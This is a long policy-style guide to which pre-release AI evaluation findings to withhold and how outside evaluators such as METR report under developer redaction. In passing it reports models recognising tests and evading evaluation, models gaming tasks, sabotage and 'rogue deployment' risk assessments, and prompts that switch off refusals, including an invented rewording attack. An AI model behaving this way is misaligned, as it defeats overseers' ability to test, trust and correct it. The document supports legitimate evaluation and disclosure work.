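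The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Apollo Research raised a related concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A longer testing period would not remove this problem, but it would give evaluators time to build more realistic tests.

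The following sentences, both invented, describe the same result:

> The model cannot help an attacker break into a computer network.

> Over four business days, we ran the model once on each of our 50 network attack tasks with its safeguards on. It completed none of them, but it could still succeed on up to about 6 per cent of similar tasks. We did not test a version without safeguards.

The first goes well beyond the evidence. The second gives readers what they need to judge the result in only three lines. SecureBio has committed to something similar, disclosing the access window, the model versions it tested and, if these were insufficient, the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state why they developed a test and which contexts the results apply to. For chemical and biological benchmarks, outsiders can use *STREAM (ChemBio)*,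 a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts, to check whether a developer's report gives enough detail. Readers should give little weight to a reassuring conclusion if the report leaves out the window, the version and the number of attempts.

A reassuring result can still be valuable when other results agree with it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current AI systems game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. But the UK AI Security Institute, which has far more time and access than most university groups, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot and considers the science too young for them to certify a system as safe.

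Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that evaluators state the assumptions behind each finding and treat it as out of date once they no longer hold. For a pre-release test, the first of these assumptions is that the developer released the version the evaluators tested.

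## Deciding which findings to withhold

When a test ends, the researcher usually has some material that should not be published immediately. The reason for withholding it determines who should decide, how long it should stay secret and how much can be published anyway. If all such material is just called "sensitive", a developer can end up protecting a trade secret with arguments that only make sense for information about pathogens.

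Evaluators who legitimately withhold findings usually do so for one of four reasons. The table combines customs from software security, biosecurity and benchmark design because evaluators have not agreed on one standard for all four.

| Reason | Who can judge | How long | What can still appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | Independent specialists in the subject | Indefinitely, with regular reviews | How capable the model is, and the method in outline |
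| A flaw not yet fixed | The finder, after hearing from the developer | Until a fix or a deadline set in advance | The type of flaw and how often it works |
| The developer's trade secrets | The developer on what is secret; a neutral expert on whether it affects the conclusions | Until the secret is public or has lost its value | All the results, and a note that something is missing |
| The evaluator's test questions | The evaluator | As long as the test is in use | Scores, format, number of questions and an example |

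### Dangerous detail

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives examples of detail that could be a security risk, such as instructions for a critical step in an attack or little-known facts about specific pathogens. A machine learning researcher working alone, without laboratory experience, may not recognise such details, and might delete the alarming words from a model's answer but leave in a practical tip that a novice would have missed. The developer may employ biologists, but it also benefits if the finding looks minor, so outside specialists are better judges. A university's biosafety committee may be able to suggest some, though such committees mostly review physical experiments.

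For material like this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. A report scored under the standard loses no marks for an omission handled this way. A university group could do the same, although the standard is mainly for developers' reports and the group would first have to find an institute willing to read its work. The statement is useful only if it explains what the institute checked, such as whether the withheld material supports the reported score, rather than just confirming that the institute saw it.

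Fixing the model does not make the dangerous instructions it gave harmless, so there is no obvious date for publishing them. The decision to withhold them should still have a review date, because a detail may by then have appeared in textbooks, or someone may have fixed the weakness that made it useful. The researcher can then release that detail. Until then, the paper can report how much help the model gave without including the instructions.

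### Flaws that need fixing

For decades, security researchers and software companies have handled unfixed flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets time to repair it, and the details then become public. The main dispute has been over who sets the publication date.

Under the older practice, the company that made the software decided which findings to withhold. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains that Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now gives every company 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. It allows up to 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready. If attackers are already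 using the flaw, the company has only seven days.

By July 2025 the team had disclosed 95 of 2,131 flaws without a fix, so companies had fixed 95.5 per cent under the deadline. The team also reports that one company's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. These are the team's own figures, without a comparison group, and companies may have become faster for other reasons. But the earlier record of slow and missing fixes is a strong argument against letting the company set the disclosure date.

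Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes software flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It publishes sooner if attackers are using the flaw and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already difficult for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter period would help.

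Google Project Zero also announces that a flaw exists long before it releases the details, listing the company, the product and the deadline on its public *Reporting Transparency* page within about a week of reporting the flaw. Willis (2025), announcing this practice as a trial, explained that a fix often passes from one company to another before it reaches users, who are not safe until they install it. AI models often reach users through a similar chain, since many companies build products on models they did not make.

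#### Adapting the system to AI

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a version of this system for AI in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the report should also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Software reports rarely need these statistics, since a software flaw is usually either present or absent.

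Under the proposal, developers would also offer people who report flaws a safe harbour and "flaw bounties", rewards that cover safety problems as well as security holes. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected. This is necessary because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present working software for reporting flaws in AI systems. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that nine allowed public disclosure but only three allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Their form has six required fields, and the reporter can send the completed report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The software keeps no copy on a server by default. It rejects reports involving sexual images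 of children, including artificial ones, and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Security researchers have tried prototypes on real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether the form increases reporting to future work.

Both projects mainly cover AI systems already in use, and the 2025 proposal focuses on researchers without a contract. Applying them to pre-release testing is therefore an inference, and several conditions differ in that setting.

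Whether to withhold a finding depends partly on timing. Secrecy does the public little harm before launch, when almost nobody outside the company can look for flaws in the new model, but from launch day anyone can. A contract could give the developer 45 days from the report before the researcher publishes, as CERT/CC does. That is close to the 30 business days that the EU's Code of Practice normally allows for released models. If the developer launches the model with the flaw still in it, the researcher could announce that day that the flaw exists and how often it works, and keep the technique private until the deadline.

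Withholding the technique matters more in AI than in software. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw barely helps attackers, because it typically publishes only one part of a longer attack and the rest takes skill and time. But a prompt that switches off a model's refusals can be the whole attack, and anyone can paste it. A researcher may therefore need to withhold the exact wording beyond the deadline if the prompt still works and leads to dangerous answers. The researcher should still report the flaw and the prompt's success rate on time, so that the developer still has a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

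The researcher and developer also have to agree on what counts as a fix. A developer can add a filter or retrain the model and still leave a flaw that appears in 2 per cent of attempts, down from 30 per cent. Rerunning the original prompts is a sensible check, but the researcher's access may have ended by then. A contract can provide for a short retest, or the researcher can repeat the prompts on the public model.

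A researcher testing an unreleased model may find an attack that probably also works on other companies' public models, but an NDA can prevent the researcher from telling those companies. Anthropic's standing policy on flaws in its own systems leaves researchers free to report similar problems elsewhere, and testing contracts should include the same permission. The researcher can then try the attack on the public models and report those results without mentioning the unreleased one.

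#### What developers offer and what they ask

Anthropic applies different rules to flaws it finds in other people's software and flaws others find in its own systems. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers the first kind. Anthropic aims to publish these flaws after 90 days or once a fix is out, whichever comes first, and usually waits 45 days after a fix before giving full technical details. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* bars researchers who find a flaw in Anthropic's systems from revealing even that the flaw exists until the company gives written notice, and sets no deadline for that notice. Although Anthropic asks only to coordinate the timing, a researcher who followed the wording literally could wait forever. The policy doesn't cover attacks on the models themselves, but Anthropic invites reports of them at a separate address.

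OpenAI's rules for flaws it finds elsewhere and for flaws in its own products are closer to each other. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI does not commit to strict publication dates for flaws it finds elsewhere. It usually waits for the owner's consent, except when the owner does not respond or attackers are using the flaw. OpenAI wants flaws in its own products kept secret until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation, and then agrees on a timetable with the finder. A university group that wants a fixed date from either company has to put it in the contract.

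#### Deadlines under strain

AI has also made the standard deadlines harder to defend, partly because models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found with its models to 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629. Many of the reports may be recent, so maintainers have not necessarily ignored the rest. Stanley (2026), who coordinates disclosure for large software projects with a 90-day limit, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the process was "bursting at the seams".

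Some maintainers have begun to doubt that secrecy achieves anything. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes a message in which Jacob Bachmeyer argues that anyone who asks a language model a similar question will get a similar result, so people should treat flaws found this way as already public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand similarly rejects the assumption that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.

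These arguments support shorter deadlines for software that everyone can inspect. They apply less to a model before launch, when only a few testers can use it. A researcher who found a flaw with an ordinary automated tool should expect others to find it soon, and so has little reason to accept a long delay.

### Test questions

Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks for this problem. Some base models (models before the final stages of training) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

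The evaluator should decide what to withhold, since it knows which questions it still uses. Secrecy makes sense while the test is in use. Once the evaluator retires the test, it can publish the harmless questions so that other scientists can check the old results.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, is a useful model for what to publish in the meantime. Its live questions are private, but its method, results and a set of examples are public. Another team cannot repeat the test exactly, but it can write comparable questions by the same procedure and see whether the models rank in the same order. This is a weaker check than rerunning the original test and takes much longer.

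A developer may still obtain questions that are withheld from a paper, because the evaluator normally has to send them through the developer's interface, where the company could record them. *M-GATE* uses terms that forbid storing the questions or training on them where providers offer such terms, but acknowledges that some exposure remains. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set away from the company's interface.

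*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes two other ways to keep models from training on test questions. A trusted third party can hold the questions and run the test, or the evaluator can release the questions in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. The paper argues for the second approach, which would remove most of the conflict with open science if it worked reliably, but university groups cannot yet count on it.

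### When a trade secret is also evidence

Trade secrets are the hardest of the four, because the information a developer most wants to hide may be what readers need to interpret the result. Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

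*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅

An evaluator may want information that the model's owner needs to protect. By one account this overlap is large, and can include the exact model version, the training data, the training methods, the model's internal workings and the version without safeguards. The problem is mutual if the owner also wants something the evaluator needs to protect, such as the test questions.

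GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in a specialised drawing language, which is less impressive given that its training data may have contained many similar drawings. Similarly, a model that solves a difficult biology problem may have reasoned its way to the answer or seen it in training, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts for the next model. The developer can often tell from the training data which is more likely, but the contents of that data are among its most valuable secrets.

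Developers have good reasons to keep details of their training methods and safeguards private. Training methods are expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy them from a paper for free. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so even a small technical detail can be valuable. A description of the safeguards could also help people get around them. A delayed paper can still be published later, but publishing a secret can't be undone. If developers lost secrets this way, they would probably give outsiders less access, and the public would learn less about the next model.

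The evaluators mainly argue that readers cannot check a conclusion without the facts behind it. The developer also has a reason to define its secrets broadly, and some of its motives may be bad. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could gain from submitting one version for testing and releasing another, or from hiding its training data to protect itself from copyright claims. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also cites two companies that hid risks from the public. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

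Those two cases are a good argument against ever treating test results as trade secrets. They are less relevant to design details, which developers have the strongest case for withholding. Researchers can often give readers the facts they need without revealing the design. The developer can give each model version an arbitrary label, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, so that readers can tell whether two tests used the same version without learning how it works. A paper can also report that the training data contained material close to the test questions without otherwise describing the data.

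When no such wording exists, a neutral expert acceptable to both sides could read the withheld fact and state publicly whether it would change the conclusion. The expert would need to understand the science and could not work for a competitor. If the fact would reverse the conclusion, the researcher should withdraw the conclusion rather than knowingly mislead readers. An agreement should also set a date when the secrecy ends, perhaps after a year or two, and require the developer to justify any extension.

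### Results that a government classifies

When a government runs the test, officials decide what to classify, and the researcher may have no say. Someone without a security clearance cannot check whether the officials were right. A researcher with clearance can see the evidence but cannot publish it without permission. Nuclear weapons are a special case in the United States, where the law treats information about their design as classified from the moment somebody creates it, even outside the government.

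Deciding which findings to withhold has become more relevant to AI testing as governments have concentrated on security. Hurel and colleagues write that the American centre's mandate shifted towards national security in 2025 and now includes looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Axios reported that the White House decided in August 2026 not to release its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced models.

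Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) criticises that decision in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He accepts that the government should hide details that could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, but argues that it can do so with specific restrictions and has no good reason to conceal which models the framework covers or the criteria for judging them. Outside scholars cannot check a test if they don't know who ran it or what counted as passing. Without that information, people may suspect political favouritism whether the government approves a model or objects to it.

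Londoño was relying on a press report about a framework that had not been published, and it may contain safeguards he could not see. The government could also reply that public criteria would let developers prepare for the test. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the questions, but hardly to publishing the definition of a covered model. His distinction also works well for academic research, because officials must justify each omission instead of classifying a whole project.

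A university researcher invited to help with such a test should ask beforehand which parts could be classified and whether they may disclose that the test took place, since a university with rules like Stanford's cannot keep the contract secret. The researcher's group can develop its method on public models with unclassified questions and publish that work separately.

### Sorting the results of a biology test

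In an invented example, a university group writes 120 short-answer questions about why laboratory experiments fail. Outside biologists judge 20 too dangerous to publish and the other 100 harmless. Without safeguards, the model being tested answers 61 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent for human specialists. With safeguards, it refuses most questions and answers 12 per cent correctly. The group also finds a way to reword questions that gets past the refusals in 9 of 30 attempts.

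"Now" in the table means as soon as the developer has announced the model and the agreed time for comments has passed.

| Item | Publish now | Publish later | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 61%, 12% and the specialists' 48% | Scores by topic, if the biologists agree | Any topic score that points to the most dangerous help |
| Method | Question format, grading, model version, safeguards on or off, and the 9 successes in 30 attempts | The rewording technique, after a fix or the deadline | The wording, if it still works and produces dangerous answers |
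| Sample size | 120 questions, and the number of runs of each | Nothing left to add | Nothing |
| Questions | One harmless example | The other 99 harmless questions, once the group retires the test | The 20 dangerous questions |
| Model outputs | The answer to the example, and the refusal rate | Answers to the 99 harmless questions | Answers to the 20 dangerous questions |

"Never" here means the group has no plan to publish. The biologists can still reconsider at a review, for instance if a dangerous question becomes common knowledge.

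The headline score can be published early because it shows how much the model knows without revealing the knowledge itself. Scores by topic need more care, since they could show a malicious reader which tasks the model helps with most. The sample size is harmless and very useful. With 120 questions, the margin of error on the 61 per cent is about 9 points either way, so readers can see that the model's lead over the specialists is probably real but may be small.

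*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires at least one example question with a sample answer, and allows heavy redaction as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is. For full marks, the report must also state whether the example is typical. The group's example is harmless by design, so the paper should say it is not typical of the 20 dangerous questions and report separate scores for the two sets if the biologists approve.

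The group can also prove later that it did not change the withheld material. Anthropic does this for software flaws by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, and the hash alone does not reveal the text. The group should publish separate hashes for the 99 harmless questions and the 20 dangerous ones, so that readers, who will eventually see only the harmless set, can check it. Before computing each hash, it should add a long string of random characters to the file so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing likely questions and comparing hashes. A government institute that holds the dangerous file can check it against its hash at any time.

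## Writing an independent report when the developer can redact it

A group that has decided what to withhold must still write a report the public can use, and the developer may then remove more. Evaluators usually handle this by writing and controlling their own public account of the confidential test, called an independent summary report. The best-documented examples come from the nonprofit METR, which has worked under several sets of terms since 2025. No university group appears to have published a report that a developer redacted, so universities can only infer lessons from METR's experience.

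### What a system card leaves out

The developer writes the system card, so it chooses which outside results to quote and what to put next to them. Even an accurate summary can mislead readers, and the evaluator cannot object in the card.

The same problem affects the risk reports in which developers assess the dangers of their own models. In August 2026 Anthropic's public report described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. METR had also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly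 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, but readers could not tell how close that guess was to two.

Evaluators who write their own report can also publish disagreements that the company would be unlikely to print in its own system card. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, saying that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and framing of a survey of Anthropic's staff, and to the way the questions were divided up.

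### What the report should state

Readers first need to know the scope of the work, because an evaluator who only read a developer's documents has learned less than one who tested the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from the company's internal risk report and that their review is relatively lightweight, so readers should not mistake it for an inspection of the company.

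The report should state what the evaluators saw and what they asked for but didn't get. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided its unredacted report, a critical review by its own staff and sample test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment relied on. It could not publish the answers, but it published the questions, so readers know what the company had to confirm. University groups could easily do the same.

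The report should also give the first and last days of access and identify the model versions, using codenames if the models are unreleased. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic gave METR codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3 that differed from the company's internal names. Readers could follow one model through METR's report without learning what Anthropic calls it.

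Methods take more space, so a summary report usually has to leave some out. METR described its approach to the Hugging Face investigation in a methodology appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. A university group should say which parts it left out and why, or readers will assume the developer removed them.

The conflict-of-interest statement should cover benefits other than money, such as the access and tokens (free use of models) that METR receives from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. A professor might have to list free computing, a grant from the developer's foundation, a former student who works for the developer, and any talks with the developer about a job.

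The redaction statement needs the most care. It should say who could remove material and on what grounds, whether they did, what reason they gave, and which conclusions relied on the missing material. It should also say how much the text changed after the developer read a draft. METR's 2025 review is unusually open about such changes. It reports that an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, compared with 9 and 3 in the published version. Anthropic had addressed some of the problems before publication, and some of the published issues were new. Without the earlier figures, readers could not tell how much the private exchange had achieved.

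The university group in the invented biology test could put all this in one paragraph:

> We tested only whether the model could explain why laboratory experiments fail. The developer gave us free access to one pre-release version, with and without safeguards, for ten business days. A former student of one author works for the developer. We wrote 120 questions and compared the model's answers with those of human specialists. The developer could remove only confidential information that it had supplied, and it removed two sentences about training because competitors could use them. Our scores do not depend on those sentences, but our view that the model had not memorised the answers does, so readers cannot check that view. We decided to withhold 20 questions that outside biologists judged dangerous.

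This paragraph separates a conclusion that readers can check from one they can't. But a precise redaction statement can reveal what was redacted. If the group had written that the two sentences made it doubt its score, readers could have guessed that the training data contained similar questions. In November 2026, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A group should agree with the developer before the test on how specific the statement can be. The right to name the affected conclusion is probably the most important part to secure.

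### METR's engagements, 2025–2026

METR's earliest work with developers gave it little to publish. Its pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude all took place under NDAs, and METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard them as audits. More recent engagements have given it much more to publish, though their terms have not improved steadily.

#### Judging the developer's own redactions

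By October 2025 Anthropic was inviting METR to comment publicly on redactions. The company had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. It gave METR the full and the redacted versions. METR's review judged the redactions by four tests:

- scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much
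- justification: whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons
- balance: whether the company's legitimate interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing
- materiality: whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Most covered technical details of how the company trained its models. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise one group of redactions, about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. METR thought the company was right to redact the estimate and details, and that no other redactions were material.

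In March 2026, METR (2026) applied the same four tests to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions. Each had a footnote, and four were meant to protect intellectual property.

These tests are useful, but they cover only what the company removed from its own document. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied a private supplement with results from its internal monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. Evidence like this leaves no visible gap in the public report, so an evaluator should list the private evidence it relied on as well as the passages the company removed.

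#### The Frontier Risk Report

METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

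METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a two-stage process. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information about itself METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry. The companies had no right to approve this report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice and made minor edits in response to their comments. This improved on earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit some reports for approval.

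Each company had the unusual right to leave the pilot for any reason, without METR announcing it, until the company approved the use of its information. If a company with embarrassing results had left, readers would not know. Medical journals adopted trial registration partly to stop studies from disappearing this way. METR could name the participants at the start of its next assessment, though some companies might then decline to take part.

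METR acknowledged making compromises. It offered the silent exit and contested only some redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. It biases a report only if the evaluator keeps equally weak claims that favor the developer, and outsiders cannot check that. Avoiding comparisons harms science more, because outsiders often learn that one company's safeguards are poor by comparing them with another's.

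METR also said in that report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But it noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, which it called a subjective judgement, and it acknowledged that it had not noted the redaction of some interesting supporting details. So when an evaluator reports no important redactions, it thinks nothing essential is missing, but the companies may still have removed other details.

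#### From August to November 2026

When OpenAI redacted non-public information from their August report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research told readers so.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October under the strictest terms of the year, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing. The evaluators said that their conclusions had not changed during the company's review, though they had made minor wording changes and improved some of the methodology. They expected different terms in future. Two days later, METR and Redwood published the summary of their OpenAI pilot. CNA reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose its redactions.

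METR set out its terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers of access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are valuable because employees may say less with a manager listening. METR also wants the right to say whether a developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms still allow a developer to redact heavily, as long as readers know about it.

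From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, puts its redaction statement before its findings. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR said that this table and notes in the text covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

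| METR's work | Developer's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, February–March | Approve or redact its own non-public information; leave silently | Companies redacted some details; METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact non-public information | OpenAI redacted some; the evaluators disclosed this |
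| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto publication; redact any part | No redactions; minor changes |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

The strictest contract led to no redactions, and a looser one led to the most. The most likely reason is that the evaluators had seen different information. The October reviewers had read one internal document, which Anthropic had also published in redacted form. The November team had seen the company's private measurements of its own progress, which competitors would want. Few redactions in past reports therefore don't guarantee few redactions after a deeper test.

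This does not show that a veto is harmless. Evaluators who know that a company can stop the report may write a more cautious first draft, and no redaction statement would reveal that. Four engagements by one nonprofit are also too few to establish a pattern. The November redactions do not show how Anthropic's newer terms for METR, which give the company a narrower right to redact, will work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from that arrangement.

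### Whether a conclusion is enough without its evidence

#### The case for publishing the evidence

The most developed argument against relying on summaries comes from inside METR, in Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity six weeks before the November report. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an outsider to confirm or disprove. She concludes that outside investigators should put less effort into verifying those claims and more into producing new evidence.

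She asks them to aim for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers could then use the evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn how their competitors handle safety, which is socially and legally difficult to discuss privately. Second, scientists outside the companies could properly take part in setting safety standards. They have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone, but less to gain from faster development. Third, the public could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly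 evaluator.

The third benefit is the most familiar to academics, because peer review has a similar purpose and reviewers cannot assess a paper from its conclusions alone.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything, because they have limited staff time and companies have trade secrets. She says the Hugging Face report comes fairly close, despite the missing prompts and code, and that a careful reader can interpret the events about as well as she can. The report's subject probably helped, because what agents did during an already public attack is easier to disclose than how a company trains its next model.

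#### Access and evidence

Other writers have questioned whether access alone will achieve much. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised them access.

For its November assessment, METR had 11 weeks and what it described as unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data. It wrote that its understanding of possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with the same access who left after three weeks might have published a different conclusion.

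Some of the information was also weak evidence even for METR. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR warned that such results are hard to interpret, and it had criticised Anthropic's own staff survey in May partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

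Redaction then kept much of the better evidence from readers. METR conceded that its report did not achieve evidence transparency and that, given the stakes, the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. The loss matters more because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. A summary loses little by leaving out the data when a benchmark score is clearly above a threshold. But METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine the evidence, and the METR team disagreed internally, so a summary gives readers one group's answer to a question that other scientists might answer differently.

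#### The case for publishing anyway

McCandlish defended the redactions on the day the report came out. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked showing other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

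The second reason is serious because publishing a technique that makes AI research faster could speed up the race that the report warns about. Cotra's hope that companies would learn from each other's reports applies best to safety methods, such as ways of monitoring AI agents, and much less to ways of training models faster. But McCandlish's two reasons are grounds for hiding the same material, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it Anthropic would have withheld for safety alone. A neutral expert who read the redacted passages could say which reason applied to each. A redaction statement from the evaluator may not do this, because the evaluator may know the company's stated reason without knowing whether it is sincere.

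The better defence of METR's report is that it told the public something they could not have learned elsewhere. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on thezvi, argued that someone who looked only at released models could still claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made this claim untenable. Including those scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could publish them despite the redactions, so its report contained some new evidence along with its verdict.

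A redacted report is better than silence, at least when it has an honest redaction statement. The case for publishing one is weaker if the evaluator could have studied a narrower question and published all the evidence, since many readers would find that smaller result more useful. The case also depends on the evaluator's reputation. METR can ask for trust partly because people have read its more open reports. A university group publishing its first redacted report has no such record in this field, so it has more reason to choose the narrower question.

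Companies may also get the benefit of outside scrutiny while showing the public very little. An "independent assessment" sounds reassuring in a news story, and few readers will reach the redaction statement. METR reduced this risk by putting the statement at the top. Evaluators could go further and put the main gap in the summary's first sentence, next to the number journalists will quote.

### A checklist, applied to the November assessment

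Readers can use the following questions for any independent summary report. The right-hand column applies them to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Question | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and what could the developer change? | METR wrote it; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| What was the question? | How far AI is speeding up research and development at one company |
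| What did the evaluators see? | Internal data and about 15 interviews, without unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models |
| How long did they have, and how quickly did they publish? | About 11 weeks; published a week after the work ended |
| Are the methods clear enough to criticise? | For benchmark trends, largely yes; for the redacted evidence, no |
| What interests might influence them? | Free access and tokens, and one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic |
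| Do they say what is missing, and why? | Yes, with a table and the company's stated reason |
| Could a reader reach a different conclusion from the public evidence? | On the pace of recent progress, yes; on what might slow it, hardly |

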